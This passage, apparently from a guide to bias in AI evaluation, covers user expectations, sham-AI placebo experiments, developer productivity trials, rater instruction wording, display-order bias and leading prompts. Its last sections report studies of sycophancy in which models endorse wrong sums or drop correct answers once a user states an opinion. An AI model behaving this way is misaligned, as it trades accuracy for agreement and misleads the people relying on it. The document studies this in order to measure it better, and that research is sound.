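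Expectation can still change how a voter prompts, but both models receive the same message. A habit of giving terse orders could suit one model better than the other, but not because of either model's reputation. The main remaining risk is that voters recognise a model by its style, which Morabito and colleagues acknowledge but did not test. They also collected no votes, so they could not show that expectation matters "at least as much" as the model, which would require measuring both influences on the same votes.

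They also recommend that any evaluation based on users' judgements either hide the models' identities or measure what users expect. Anonymous leaderboards already hide identities, though imperfectly.

The conclusion is more convincing for ratings of named products, such as satisfaction surveys and the thumbs-up button in a chat window. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven named assistants, recruited mostly through online technology communities. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had switched from a competitor. Both groups rated the same product, so the difference must come from the users. It could reflect what they were used to, but people who have already left one assistant may also be harder to please.

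The same problem affects Klesel and Messer's *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), which let people choose between a model with five stars for performance and a more energy-efficient one with three. Both options were actually GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people who saw the energy labels, 68 chose the three-star option. They were less satisfied afterwards than those who chose the five-star option (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated the model's quality lower, although they wrote about as many prompts, of about the same length. The low star rating may have made their experience worse, or the people who chose the efficient model may have been less impressed by AI to begin with. Assigning the options at random would have distinguished between these explanations.

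### Experiments with sham AI

Researchers in human-computer interaction studied this kind of effect before chatbots became common. They borrowed the idea of a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, and told people that an AI was helping them when it wasn't.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments. In the second, 75 people solved 40 word puzzles with a supposed AI and 40 without. The researchers told them that the AI read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and chose puzzles of suitable difficulty. In fact, the system did not adapt the puzzles. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it. Afterwards they lowered their ratings of their performance in both conditions by about the same amount,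 so they still thought they had done better with the AI.

The same webcam story had not significantly raised expectations in the first experiment, in which each of 255 people experienced only one condition. A simpler story, that the puzzles got easier after mistakes, did raise expectations, and the people who heard it also rated their performance higher afterwards.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) used working chatbots and varied what people believed about the chatbots' motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health companion for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the companion cared about them, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked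 to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that replies by simple rules.

People who were told that the chatbot cared rated its advice as more effective. They also wrote to it more warmly, it replied more warmly, and the tone of the conversation kept improving. The opposite happened among people who thought it was manipulative. This is the clearest evidence that an expectation can change what a model produces, so the groups were no longer rating quite the same thing. The priming had stronger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. The negative description was the least convincing, since only 44% of those who heard it believed it, while 88% believed the positive one.

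Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, had even more trouble lowering expectations. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. In half the trials, an AI was supposedly adjusting the pace to each person's stress, measured through electrodes on the fingers. The researchers told some people that the system had improved performance in the past, and others that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI.

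This may be partly because people don't read instructions closely. In an online follow-up, 90 people saw the negative description, and some had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those people no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, though they still expected to be faster and do better overall.

Kloft and colleagues also found a small improvement in measured performance. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when the sham AI was supposedly on and 611 when it was off, and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the improvement was no larger among them than among the doubters. This is some evidence against belief as the cause, although people may have claimed doubts because the researchers had just told them about the deception.

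In the most recent of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse under three conditions. One condition involved no supposed AI. In another, an AI was supposedly predicting and smoothing the mouse's movements. In the third, the AI was also supposedly reading the student's pulse and sweat through a sensor under the other hand. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the set-up more believable.

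The task follows Fitts' law, which relates the time needed to reach a target to its difficulty:

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance / width).

Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit of difficulty. Dividing difficulty by time gives throughput, which reflects both speed and accuracy. On a seven-point scale, students' expectations averaged 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each supposed AI. Throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the supposed AIs, differences well within chance. Students did not report significantly lower workload, better performance or better usability with the supposed AIs. In interviews, however, some described the supposedly predictive version as smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick even when asked directly.

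### Why some effects last and others disappear

The three sham experiments agree better than their headlines suggest once the questions are separated by type.

| Experiment | Comparison question also asked before use | Other questions after use | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, word puzzles | Still favoured the sham AI | No significant difference in workload | No difference |
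| Kloft and colleagues, letters | Still favoured the sham AI | No difference in workload; neutral on whether the AI had improved performance | Slightly better |
| von Felten and colleagues, mouse | Not repeated after use | No significant difference in workload or usability | No difference |

The lasting effects appeared on questions that people had answered before they started. Someone who predicted 24 correct answers with the AI and 21 without may later report a similar gap to be consistent, or because they remember that prediction more easily than the puzzles. Repeating a question may also suggest to people that the researcher expects a difference. If any of this happened, part of the lasting effect comes from the questionnaire. Morabito and colleagues also asked the same questions before and after use, so the questionnaire could also explain part of their remaining gap.

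Consistency can't explain everything, because the students with the mouse had made no earlier statement about smoothness. Still, an interviewer who asks about AI support invites people to describe some. Unlike a mouse, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' chatbots could respond to what people expected of them, so the effect could grow during the conversation. People also have less evidence when they judge mental health advice. A student who misses a target sees it immediately, but someone who has received comforting advice may not find out for months whether it was any good.

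Von Felten and colleagues chose a sample of 28 people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. A team evaluating an AI system should expect the largest effects where people converse with it, can't check the results, and answer broad questions about how much it helped.

### When people know whether they have AI

Trials of AI assistance usually compare people working with AI and people working without it, and participants cannot be blinded to which condition they are in. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the best-known example, a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers predicted that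 AI would reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers recorded their screens but reported their own working times, so their expectations could have biased the measurement. That bias should have made work with AI look faster, but the reported times were longer with AI. Expectation may instead have affected the work itself. METR lists excessive optimism about AI as one probable cause of the slowdown, since a developer who is confident that AI will help may keep prompting long after writing the code by hand would have been quicker.

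This trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up developers today. It is still a good reason to distrust surveys about productivity, because if METR had only asked the developers, it would have reported a 20% time saving.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025, but many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves, because some developers refused to take part and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

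Developers' expectations biased this trial before work began, because the tasks on which they expected the most help from AI were the most likely to be missing. Timing the remaining tasks more accurately can't correct this. A team can at least measure the bias by first collecting the full list of tasks, with a forecast of how long each would take with and without AI, and then recording which tasks people withdraw. If the forecast time savings are much larger for the withdrawn tasks than for the rest, the trial's estimate applies only to the kind of work that people were willing to do without AI.

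### Equalising and measuring expectations

When both groups in a comparison use an AI, most of the bias is easy to prevent. A company comparing its old and new assistants can introduce both under the same neutral name with the same short text, leaving out the release date, benchmark scores and words like "advanced". Software should display the introduction, since a researcher who reads it aloud may sound more enthusiastic about one version. The introduction only has to make people's general expectations of AI equal in both groups. It won't remove those expectations, which Kloft and colleagues found hard to lower even with open criticism.

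If the company also wants to know how much its marketing affects ratings, it can give half the users of each assistant the neutral text and half the marketing text. It can then separate the effect of the text from the effect of the assistant, as Sun and colleagues separated label from source in their study of health answers. For this, it would use the ratings collected after use, not just the change since the first questionnaire.

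A sham condition is useful when an AI system would otherwise be compared only with no AI. Kosch and colleagues distinguish a *placebo study*, which compares a sham with nothing to measure the effect of expectation, from a *placebo-controlled study*, which compares a working system with a sham to measure what the system adds. Suppose people rate their own performance 5.0 with no assistant, 5.6 with a sham and 5.9 with the real one. Comparing the real assistant with no assistant would credit it with a gain of 0.9 points, but 0.6 points of that gain also appeared with the sham. Such controls are rare. When Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library for studies of placebo effects, only four of the 27 they found used one.

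Shams work only for help that people can't see directly, such as software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises in the background. They don't work for chatbots, because people would notice if one didn't answer. The nearest substitute is a weaker model with the same description, which shows what the better model adds but not what AI adds compared with no AI. Any sham also requires deceiving participants, so an ethics board should approve it, and the researchers should tell participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Before revealing the deception, the researchers should ask participants whether they suspected anything, to avoid the hindsight that may have affected Kloft and colleagues' figures.

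When participants must know what they are using, the team should ask them what they expect before they begin. A specific question, such as how many of the 40 puzzles they expect to solve, is better than a general one about their opinion of AI. If the two groups have similar expectations, expectation is less likely to explain a difference in ratings. If their expectations differ, adjusting for them statistically only partly solves the problem. People who expect to do well are often right because they know their own abilities, so the adjustment can remove real differences along with the bias. Asking about expectations may also influence later answers, so the team may want to ask only a random half of the participants and check whether their final ratings differ from the others'.

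The best way to protect the final measurement is to rely less on what participants say about the assistant. The main result should come from something like the number of errors in the finished report, the time the task took, or a later test taken without help. If the work needs human judgement, graders who don't know which assistant each person used should score it. When Morabito and colleagues checked GPT-5's scores, their human raters didn't know which model had helped with each submission or how the web page had described that model.

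Blinding the graders removes bias from the scoring but not from the work being scored. If people prompt one assistant more carefully because they admire it, their reports may really be better, and a blinded grader will correctly score them higher. To check for this, a team can run the first message each person wrote through the same model and have blinded raters compare the two groups' answers. Later messages can't be used because they reply to what the original assistant said. If one group's first messages get better answers, that group was prompting better, and its lead in the main results is not entirely due to the assistant.

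## Wording the question and instructions for raters

Even when graders don't know which assistant produced a report, the wording of the question and instructions can convey what whoever wrote them hopes to find.

Raters need instructions that define what they are judging, so some influence on their scores is legitimate. For example, if a team tells raters to check the medical facts in an answer and ignore its tone, the scores will change, as they should. *Framing*, by contrast, changes people's answers while asking for the same judgement, and demand characteristics signal which answer the researcher hopes for.

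Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, give invented examples of framing bias and demand characteristics. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" has a framing problem because it assumes that A is more fluent. Asking how the two sentences compare in fluency removes the assumption. In the example of demand characteristics, a researcher has a model that ends every sentence with a full stop, and tells raters in the task description that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks. Paid raters who want to please the researcher then know what to choose.

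The rule about full stops is suspect because it came from someone who had seen the model's outputs, though it could also pass for a definition of formality. The team can check by asking whether they would have written the same definition before seeing any outputs.

Readers can rarely make this check. Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human evaluation, only eight reported the wording of their questions.

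### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, measured how much a question alone can change people's choices. Raters compared pairs of short drives by a delivery van on a grid. The van lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The raters had learned the rules by driving the van themselves.

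Suppose one drive detours to collect two coins and another goes straight to the destination. The first has the higher score so far, which the researchers call *partial return*. The second has less *regret*, meaning that it is closer to the best possible play. Anyone training a program on the raters' choices has to assume which of these the raters are judging.

One group answered a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Two other groups answered questions that the researchers wrote to encourage one of the two judgements.

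| Question | Intended judgement | Choices that fit it, neutral question | Choices that fit it, this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Higher score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Less regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The first question produced a statistically significant shift (p = 0.016) and the second did not (p = 0.71). The tests treat the choices as independent, but each group's 434 to 442 usable choices came from only nine people, so the ten-point rise is less certain than its p-value suggests.

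Asking about immediate outcomes changes what raters are supposed to judge, so the experiment is better evidence that raters follow definitions than that framing sways them. Even so, over a third of their choices didn't fit the definition. Training worked better in a separate experiment, in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate the score so far and gave them practice with feedback. Afterwards, 75.5% of their choices fitted that score, compared with 53.7% in an untrained group.

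A follow-up showed how hard it is to predict the effect of a question's wording. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make them give weight to where the van ended up, including by luck. These people's choices did not shift significantly in that direction, but shifted towards judging the quality of the decisions. The researchers had written another question, about "better decision-making", to produce that second shift, but it had no significant effect on another ten people.

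For the first experiment, the researchers proposed candidate questions and ranked them by how well they expected each to work. One of their two top-ranked questions failed, so expert opinion is a poor substitute for testing the questions.

A driving game with known rules shows that wording affects results, but not how many points a new question would move in a comparison of written answers. A team can use this effect well or badly. A company that needs complete answers for a legal database should ask raters which answer is more complete. If it asks that question because its new assistant writes at length, it is wording the comparison so that its assistant wins.

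### Raters without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the responses in preference data are not preferences. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Many gave an almost unrelated answer when asked the same political question months later. Other people form a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The average of such responses may not reflect anybody's values.

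In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see how the rater's opinion of the exchange could explain such different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether wording affected the ratings in PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version.

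Different wording may not have caused all of these differences. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell from the data how much the ratings would have changed anyway. The group averages also changed less than individual ratings did. They were equal for a pair about executives' education. For a pair about software security, they were about one point apart, although 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. Only the reactor pair had a large difference between its averages, 15 points.

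*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some idea of how much people change their minds when the wording stays the same. Ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" rather than "slightly better".

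Consistent with this result, Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choices between answers of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences. Wording is therefore most likely to change the result when two models are nearly equal or the question is about values. A rater's explanation doesn't prove that a preference is stable, since people sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

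The best-known number in *Position* comes from changing which raters were included, without rewording any question. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's harm ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They then simulated five-rater panels that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

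This shows that the choice of raters can change a safety verdict, but not that the excluded raters lacked real preferences. A theme such as self-harm can include both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent. Using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent ones also flipped 11. Some verdicts were probably close enough that many changes of panel would have flipped them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

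They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. One pair showed a significant difference (p = 0.025) and the other did not. The average shift was 17.7 points, yet only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The survey also reworded the prompts people were rating, not the question they were asked. On its own, it is weak evidence that the wording of a rating question matters.

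### Anchors, examples and the order of questions

A number in the instructions can anchor ratings. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 people rated the readability and coherence of chatbot replies using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a score of 100.

| Layout | Average rating without reference | Average rating with reference |
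|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| One question per screen | 61.3 | 69.0 |

The reference reply and its score always appeared together, so either could have raised the ratings. Raters who saw them also agreed more with one another in three of the four comparisons. That doesn't make their ratings more accurate, because a shared anchor can produce agreement, just as a shared expectation can.

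An anchor that raises every model's score by 14 points doesn't change the models' ranking, but it makes the scores incomparable with those from a study that used a different anchor or none.

Examples in the guidelines are a greater danger because they can favour one model. Schoch and colleagues imagine a researcher who has read a model's outputs for months and then picks some formal sentences to show raters what "formal" means. The researcher unintentionally picks sentences that resemble the model's, and raters then favour outputs that resemble the examples. The case is hypothetical, but avoiding the problem takes little effort. Someone who has seen neither model's outputs can write the examples, and good and bad examples can have the same range of lengths and layouts.

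Earlier questions can also influence later ones. For *Command A* (2025), a report on one of Cohere's language models, raters scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, could then mark common faults, and finally chose between the answers. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters made an overall choice first, and the software locked it before they answered six detailed questions.

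Cohere's order makes raters examine each answer before choosing, but a list of faults also draws their attention to those faults. If the list includes "too brief" but not "too long", it could favour the wordier model. Having raters lock in their overall choice before they see the list prevents this, but makes the choice less considered.

### Rewriting a leading instruction

Suppose a company is comparing its old assistant with a new one that writes longer answers. Every line of the draft instructions below favors the new assistant, even though neither assistant is named.

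| Draft line | Problem | Neutral line |
|---|---|---|
| "We have spent six months making our answers more complete." | Demand characteristic: it reveals what the team hopes to find | "You will see a customer's request and two answers to it." |
| "A good answer covers every side of the topic." | A definition that suits the new assistant | "A helpful answer lets the customer do what they asked about. It can be short or long." |
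| "Here is an excellent answer", followed by 400 words under headings | An anchor in the new assistant's style | Four examples by an outsider: a good and a poor short answer, and a good and a poor long one |
| "Most people so far have preferred the fuller answer." | Demand characteristic: it suggests a correct choice | Delete the line |
| "How much better is the fuller answer?" | Framing: it assumes the result | "Which answer is more helpful to this customer?" |
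| "Much better, slightly better or no better" | A scale with no way to prefer the shorter answer | "Left much better, left slightly better, about the same, right slightly better, right much better" |

The second line is the hardest to judge. If customers need every side of the topic, the original definition is right and the neutral one would hide a real advantage. The team should choose the definition based on what customers need, before anyone compares the assistants' answers.

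Some evidence supports deleting the first line. Schoch and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people who knew which of two systems the interviewer had developed were more likely to say they preferred that system, even when it was worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided a similar hint. It studied how AI models should use what they remember about a user, but it asked raters for an overall preference without presenting more personal answers as better.

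The evidence that raters follow a claimed majority is less clear than it looks. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) falsely told people that 85% of others preferred one of two answers. People chose that answer 47% of the time. They compare this with a baseline of 25%, which is how often someone choosing at random would pick that answer in both display orders. But a rater who ignored the claim and always picked the better answer would agree with a randomly placed claim about half the time. A proper test needs a second group that judges the same pairs without the claim. Instructions should leave out such claims anyway, because they can't improve anyone's judgement.

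Neutral instructions still have to be specific. "Which answer is better?" leaves each rater to choose a criterion, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even "helpful" can mean informative, comforting or practical. Raters may also judge an answer's accuracy by its manner. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that assertive wording distorted raters' perception of how many factual errors an answer contained. Arena's 2024 adjustment for length and formatting doesn't measure assertiveness. If accuracy matters, it is better to ask about it separately and give raters a source to check against.

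### Cancelling the effect of display order

Raters who find two answers equally good may choose whichever comes first or takes less effort to select. In Chi, Chen and colleagues' *Copilot Arena* (2025), programmers saw two code suggestions, one above the other. They pressed Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, so the top one needed one fewer key. The researchers randomised which model's code was on top.

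There is little evidence on how strongly people favour one position in a pair. Koo and colleagues showed people pairs of outputs in both orders and counted how often they chose the same position both times. People did this 20% of the time for the more favoured position, slightly below the 24% or 25% expected from random choice. This shows no sign of a strong bias, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

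LLM judges can show much stronger position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to pick a winner.

*Counterbalancing* means showing each model equally often in each position. Suppose raters who judge the text prefer the new assistant 60% of the time, but in 20% of all votes they can't decide and click on the left. The new assistant then wins 68% of votes when it is on the left (0.8 × 60% + 20%) and 48% when it is on the right (0.8 × 60%). With 1,000 votes, the result depends on the display:

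| New assistant on the left | Wins on the left | Wins on the right | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 680 of 1,000 | – | 68% |
| In 700 votes | 476 of 700 | 144 of 300 | 62% |
| In 500 votes | 340 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 58% |
| Never | – | 480 of 1,000 | 48% |

If the new assistant's answers are always shown on the right, it loses even though raters prefer them. Counterbalancing the positions gives it 58%. The 200 careless clicks no longer favour either assistant, but they still pull the result towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same pull towards 50% among language models choosing between texts, where position decided a median of 40% of items.

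The team can estimate the dilution from its own votes. The gap between 68% and 48% implies that position decided 20% of them. Removing those 200 votes, 100 of which went to each assistant, leaves 480 wins out of 800, or 60%. This estimate holds only if position-driven votes all go to the same side and are no more common for one assistant than for the other. An "about the same" option also helps, because undecided raters can choose it instead of picking a winner.

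A team shouldn't reuse another study's correction for order bias, because the bias seems to depend on the question. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a language model favoured the second of two statements in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in another.

Tossing a coin for each pair balances the positions only on average. In 200 pairs, the new assistant will usually be on the left between 86 and 114 times. In the example above, 114 placements on the left would raise the new assistant's win rate by 1.4 points. Shuffling a list of exactly 100 "left" and 100 "right" entries removes this error and is just as unpredictable for the rater.

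The order of the pairs also needs care. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, shuffled the pairs for each rater and never showed the same advertised brand or product twice in a row. This makes a reaction to one pair less likely to carry over to the next.

### Giving two wordings to random halves

Researchers can test directly whether wording matters by writing two versions of the question and randomly assigning each rater to one. Both groups should see the same pairs, with the same counterbalancing. Assigning the versions by date or recruitment website would mix the effect of wording with differences between the raters.

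Suppose 800 people each judge one pair. Half answer "Which answer is more helpful to this customer?" and half answer "Which answer would you rather receive?" The new assistant wins 52% of votes in the first half and 61% in the second. The difference is 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 16), so the wording probably affected the votes. With only 100 people in each half, the interval would run from about −5 to 23, and the same gap could easily be chance. Having fewer raters judge many pairs each doesn't solve this, because the analysis then has to compare raters, not individual votes.

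When raters score one output at a time, the team should compare the gap between the models' scores under each wording. If one wording raises both models' scores by half a point, it has changed how generous raters are but not which model they prefer.

If the two questions were meant to measure the same thing but give different results, the team should publish both results, because nothing in the data shows that 61% is more correct than 52%. If the questions measure different things, both results can be right, since an answer can suit the customer and still annoy the rater. In that case, the team should preregister the question that fits its purpose as the main one.

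If each half of the raters sees a different version of the instructions, similar win rates don't prove that either version is neutral, because both may contain the same hint. After the last vote, the team can ask raters what they think it was hoping to find. If most of them say "that longer answers are better", the instructions need another rewrite.

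## Prompting the model without supplying the answer

A team can hint at the result it hopes for in its prompts to the model, as well as in its instructions to raters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant can find weaknesses in business plans, and writes, "The sales forecast looks too high to me. What do you think?" The assistant explains at length why the forecast is too high. Raters who read only the explanation will credit the assistant with spotting a problem that the researcher pointed out, even if the assistant's name is hidden from them.

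Supplying the answer in the prompt is the closest counterpart to Clever Hans, the horse whose audience credited him with sums his questioners had done. A researcher's expectation can affect a model's answers in three ways. The prompt can suggest the expected answer, the researcher can keep rewording the prompt until that answer appears, or the team can put more work into the prompts for the model it favours.

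### Leading questions about a model's inner life

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, released conversations in which the company's dialogue model LaMDA described itself as sentient. In the transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient? An Interview*, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA replies, "Absolutely." His question takes LaMDA's sentience for granted, so a model that tends to agree will affirm that it is sentient as well as that it wants people to know. The transcript also marks some of Lemoine's lines as edited, so readers can't tell which words LaMDA was answering.

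*Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 answered that it was not conscious when asked plainly, but claimed "a form of simulated consciousness" when the prompt implied that it was conscious.

The text before a neutral question can still lead the model. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used the question "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?", which allows the answer "none". According to the essay *claude and performative uncertainty*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an experience in at most 2% of control conversations, but in 100% of those that began with an exercise in self-reference. Without the controls, these reports would have looked like unprompted answers to an open question.

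The controls show that the lead-in produced the reports, but they can't show that the models have no experiences. Šekrst (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026) searched the training text of two families of small open models for stock denials of consciousness. The denials were almost absent from the general text used first in training but common in the example dialogues developers added later. The developers had supplied that answer too, so Šekrst considers a trained denial no better as evidence than a trained affirmation.

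Some newer models are harder to lead on this subject. Eleos AI Research interviewed Claude Mythos Preview about its welfare and found it significantly less suggestible than Claude Opus 4.

### How far a stated opinion moves a model

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that Google's PaLM models would endorse a wrong sum if the user did, even when the models could identify it as wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another 2023 experiment, in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks.

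More recent figures are still large. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users said "I believe the answer is X" when X was wrong. Seven model families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with family averages ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Such a rate can overstate sycophancy if it includes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) used a control to deal with this problem. Eleven models judged whether the narrator of each of 240 short moral stories had done wrong. The researchers then added one line from the user, such as a fairly confident statement of the opposite verdict, and asked again. In the control, they asked again without that line, because models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice. The opposing opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict 38.1 percentage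 points more often than the control did, Claude Sonnet 5's 25.5 points more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 2.9 points more often. It had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

The effect of a leading prompt was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers had been close to evenly split than on stories where they had always agreed. Leading prompts therefore bias results most on the questions a model answers least consistently.

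A model's resistance to one kind of pressure was a poor predictor of its resistance to another. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without proposing the opposite one, GPT-5 mini moved by only 4.7 points, but Sonnet 4.6 moved by 15.2. Changing an answer is not always sycophantic. On arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and usually got it right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

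*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The study presented each option in turn as the user's favourite, so that a model's own preference cancelled out. Saying "I've settled on Willow" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the question with "right?" had a less consistent effect and made many newer models agree less. These models still agreed more after the plain statement. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on".

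Parikh also found that the effect of "right?" depended on which neutral question it was compared with.

| Neutral question | Agreement, neutral | Agreement, "right?" | Models agreeing significantly less with "right?" | Models agreeing significantly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Willow the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 35 | 8 |
| The same question after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 14 | 12 |
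| "Should I go with Willow?" | 71% | 54% | 81 | 0 |

The last row would best support a researcher who expects models to resist leading questions, and the second row would suit one who expects no overall effect. Expectancy can therefore bias the choice of a neutral baseline as much as the choice of a leading prompt, so a team should choose the baseline before seeing any answers.

When raters read whole answers, one-sidedness may matter more than outright agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including leading models as of September 2026, and found that all of them gave more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no trend over time. If a prompt reveals which way the researcher leans, raters may credit the model for a well-argued case when it would have argued the other side just as well had the prompt leaned that way.

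### Rewording until the expected answer appears

A researcher may write a prompt that doesn't hint at the expected answer, get a different answer, decide that the wording confused the model and try again. Each revision can be reasonable. But if the researcher stops only when the expected answer appears, the researcher supplies the answer by choosing when to stop, as the questioner did for Hans with a jerk of the head.

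*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares rewording a prompt until it gives the desired result to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If there is no real effect and each wording has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Different wordings of one prompt tend to give related results, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a result found this way may look reproducible, because anyone who reruns the published prompt on the same model may get a similar output. As the title suggests, researchers can avoid this by preregistering a prompt and analysis before the model they will test is released.

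This kind of selection is still possible with strong models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four prompts that are easy for people. The prompts in a group need the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. They ran each prompt six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a group, four per prompt.

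Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 93.4% of single attempts. Over 16 attempts per group, it got at least one right for every group but all 16 right for only 73.7% of groups. Someone who wanted to show that it can do a task would therefore always find a success within 16 attempts, while someone who wanted to show that it can't would find a failure for about a quarter of the groups. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts, so a small rewording was often enough to turn failure into success.

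Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so answers to ordinary questions probably vary less. On some subjects they hardly vary. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question about values, whereas people did so about 85% of the time. But *Don't Ask* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' answers to a questionnaire about their welfare changed when the questions were reworded without changing their meaning. A team therefore has to test how stable the answers to its own questions are.

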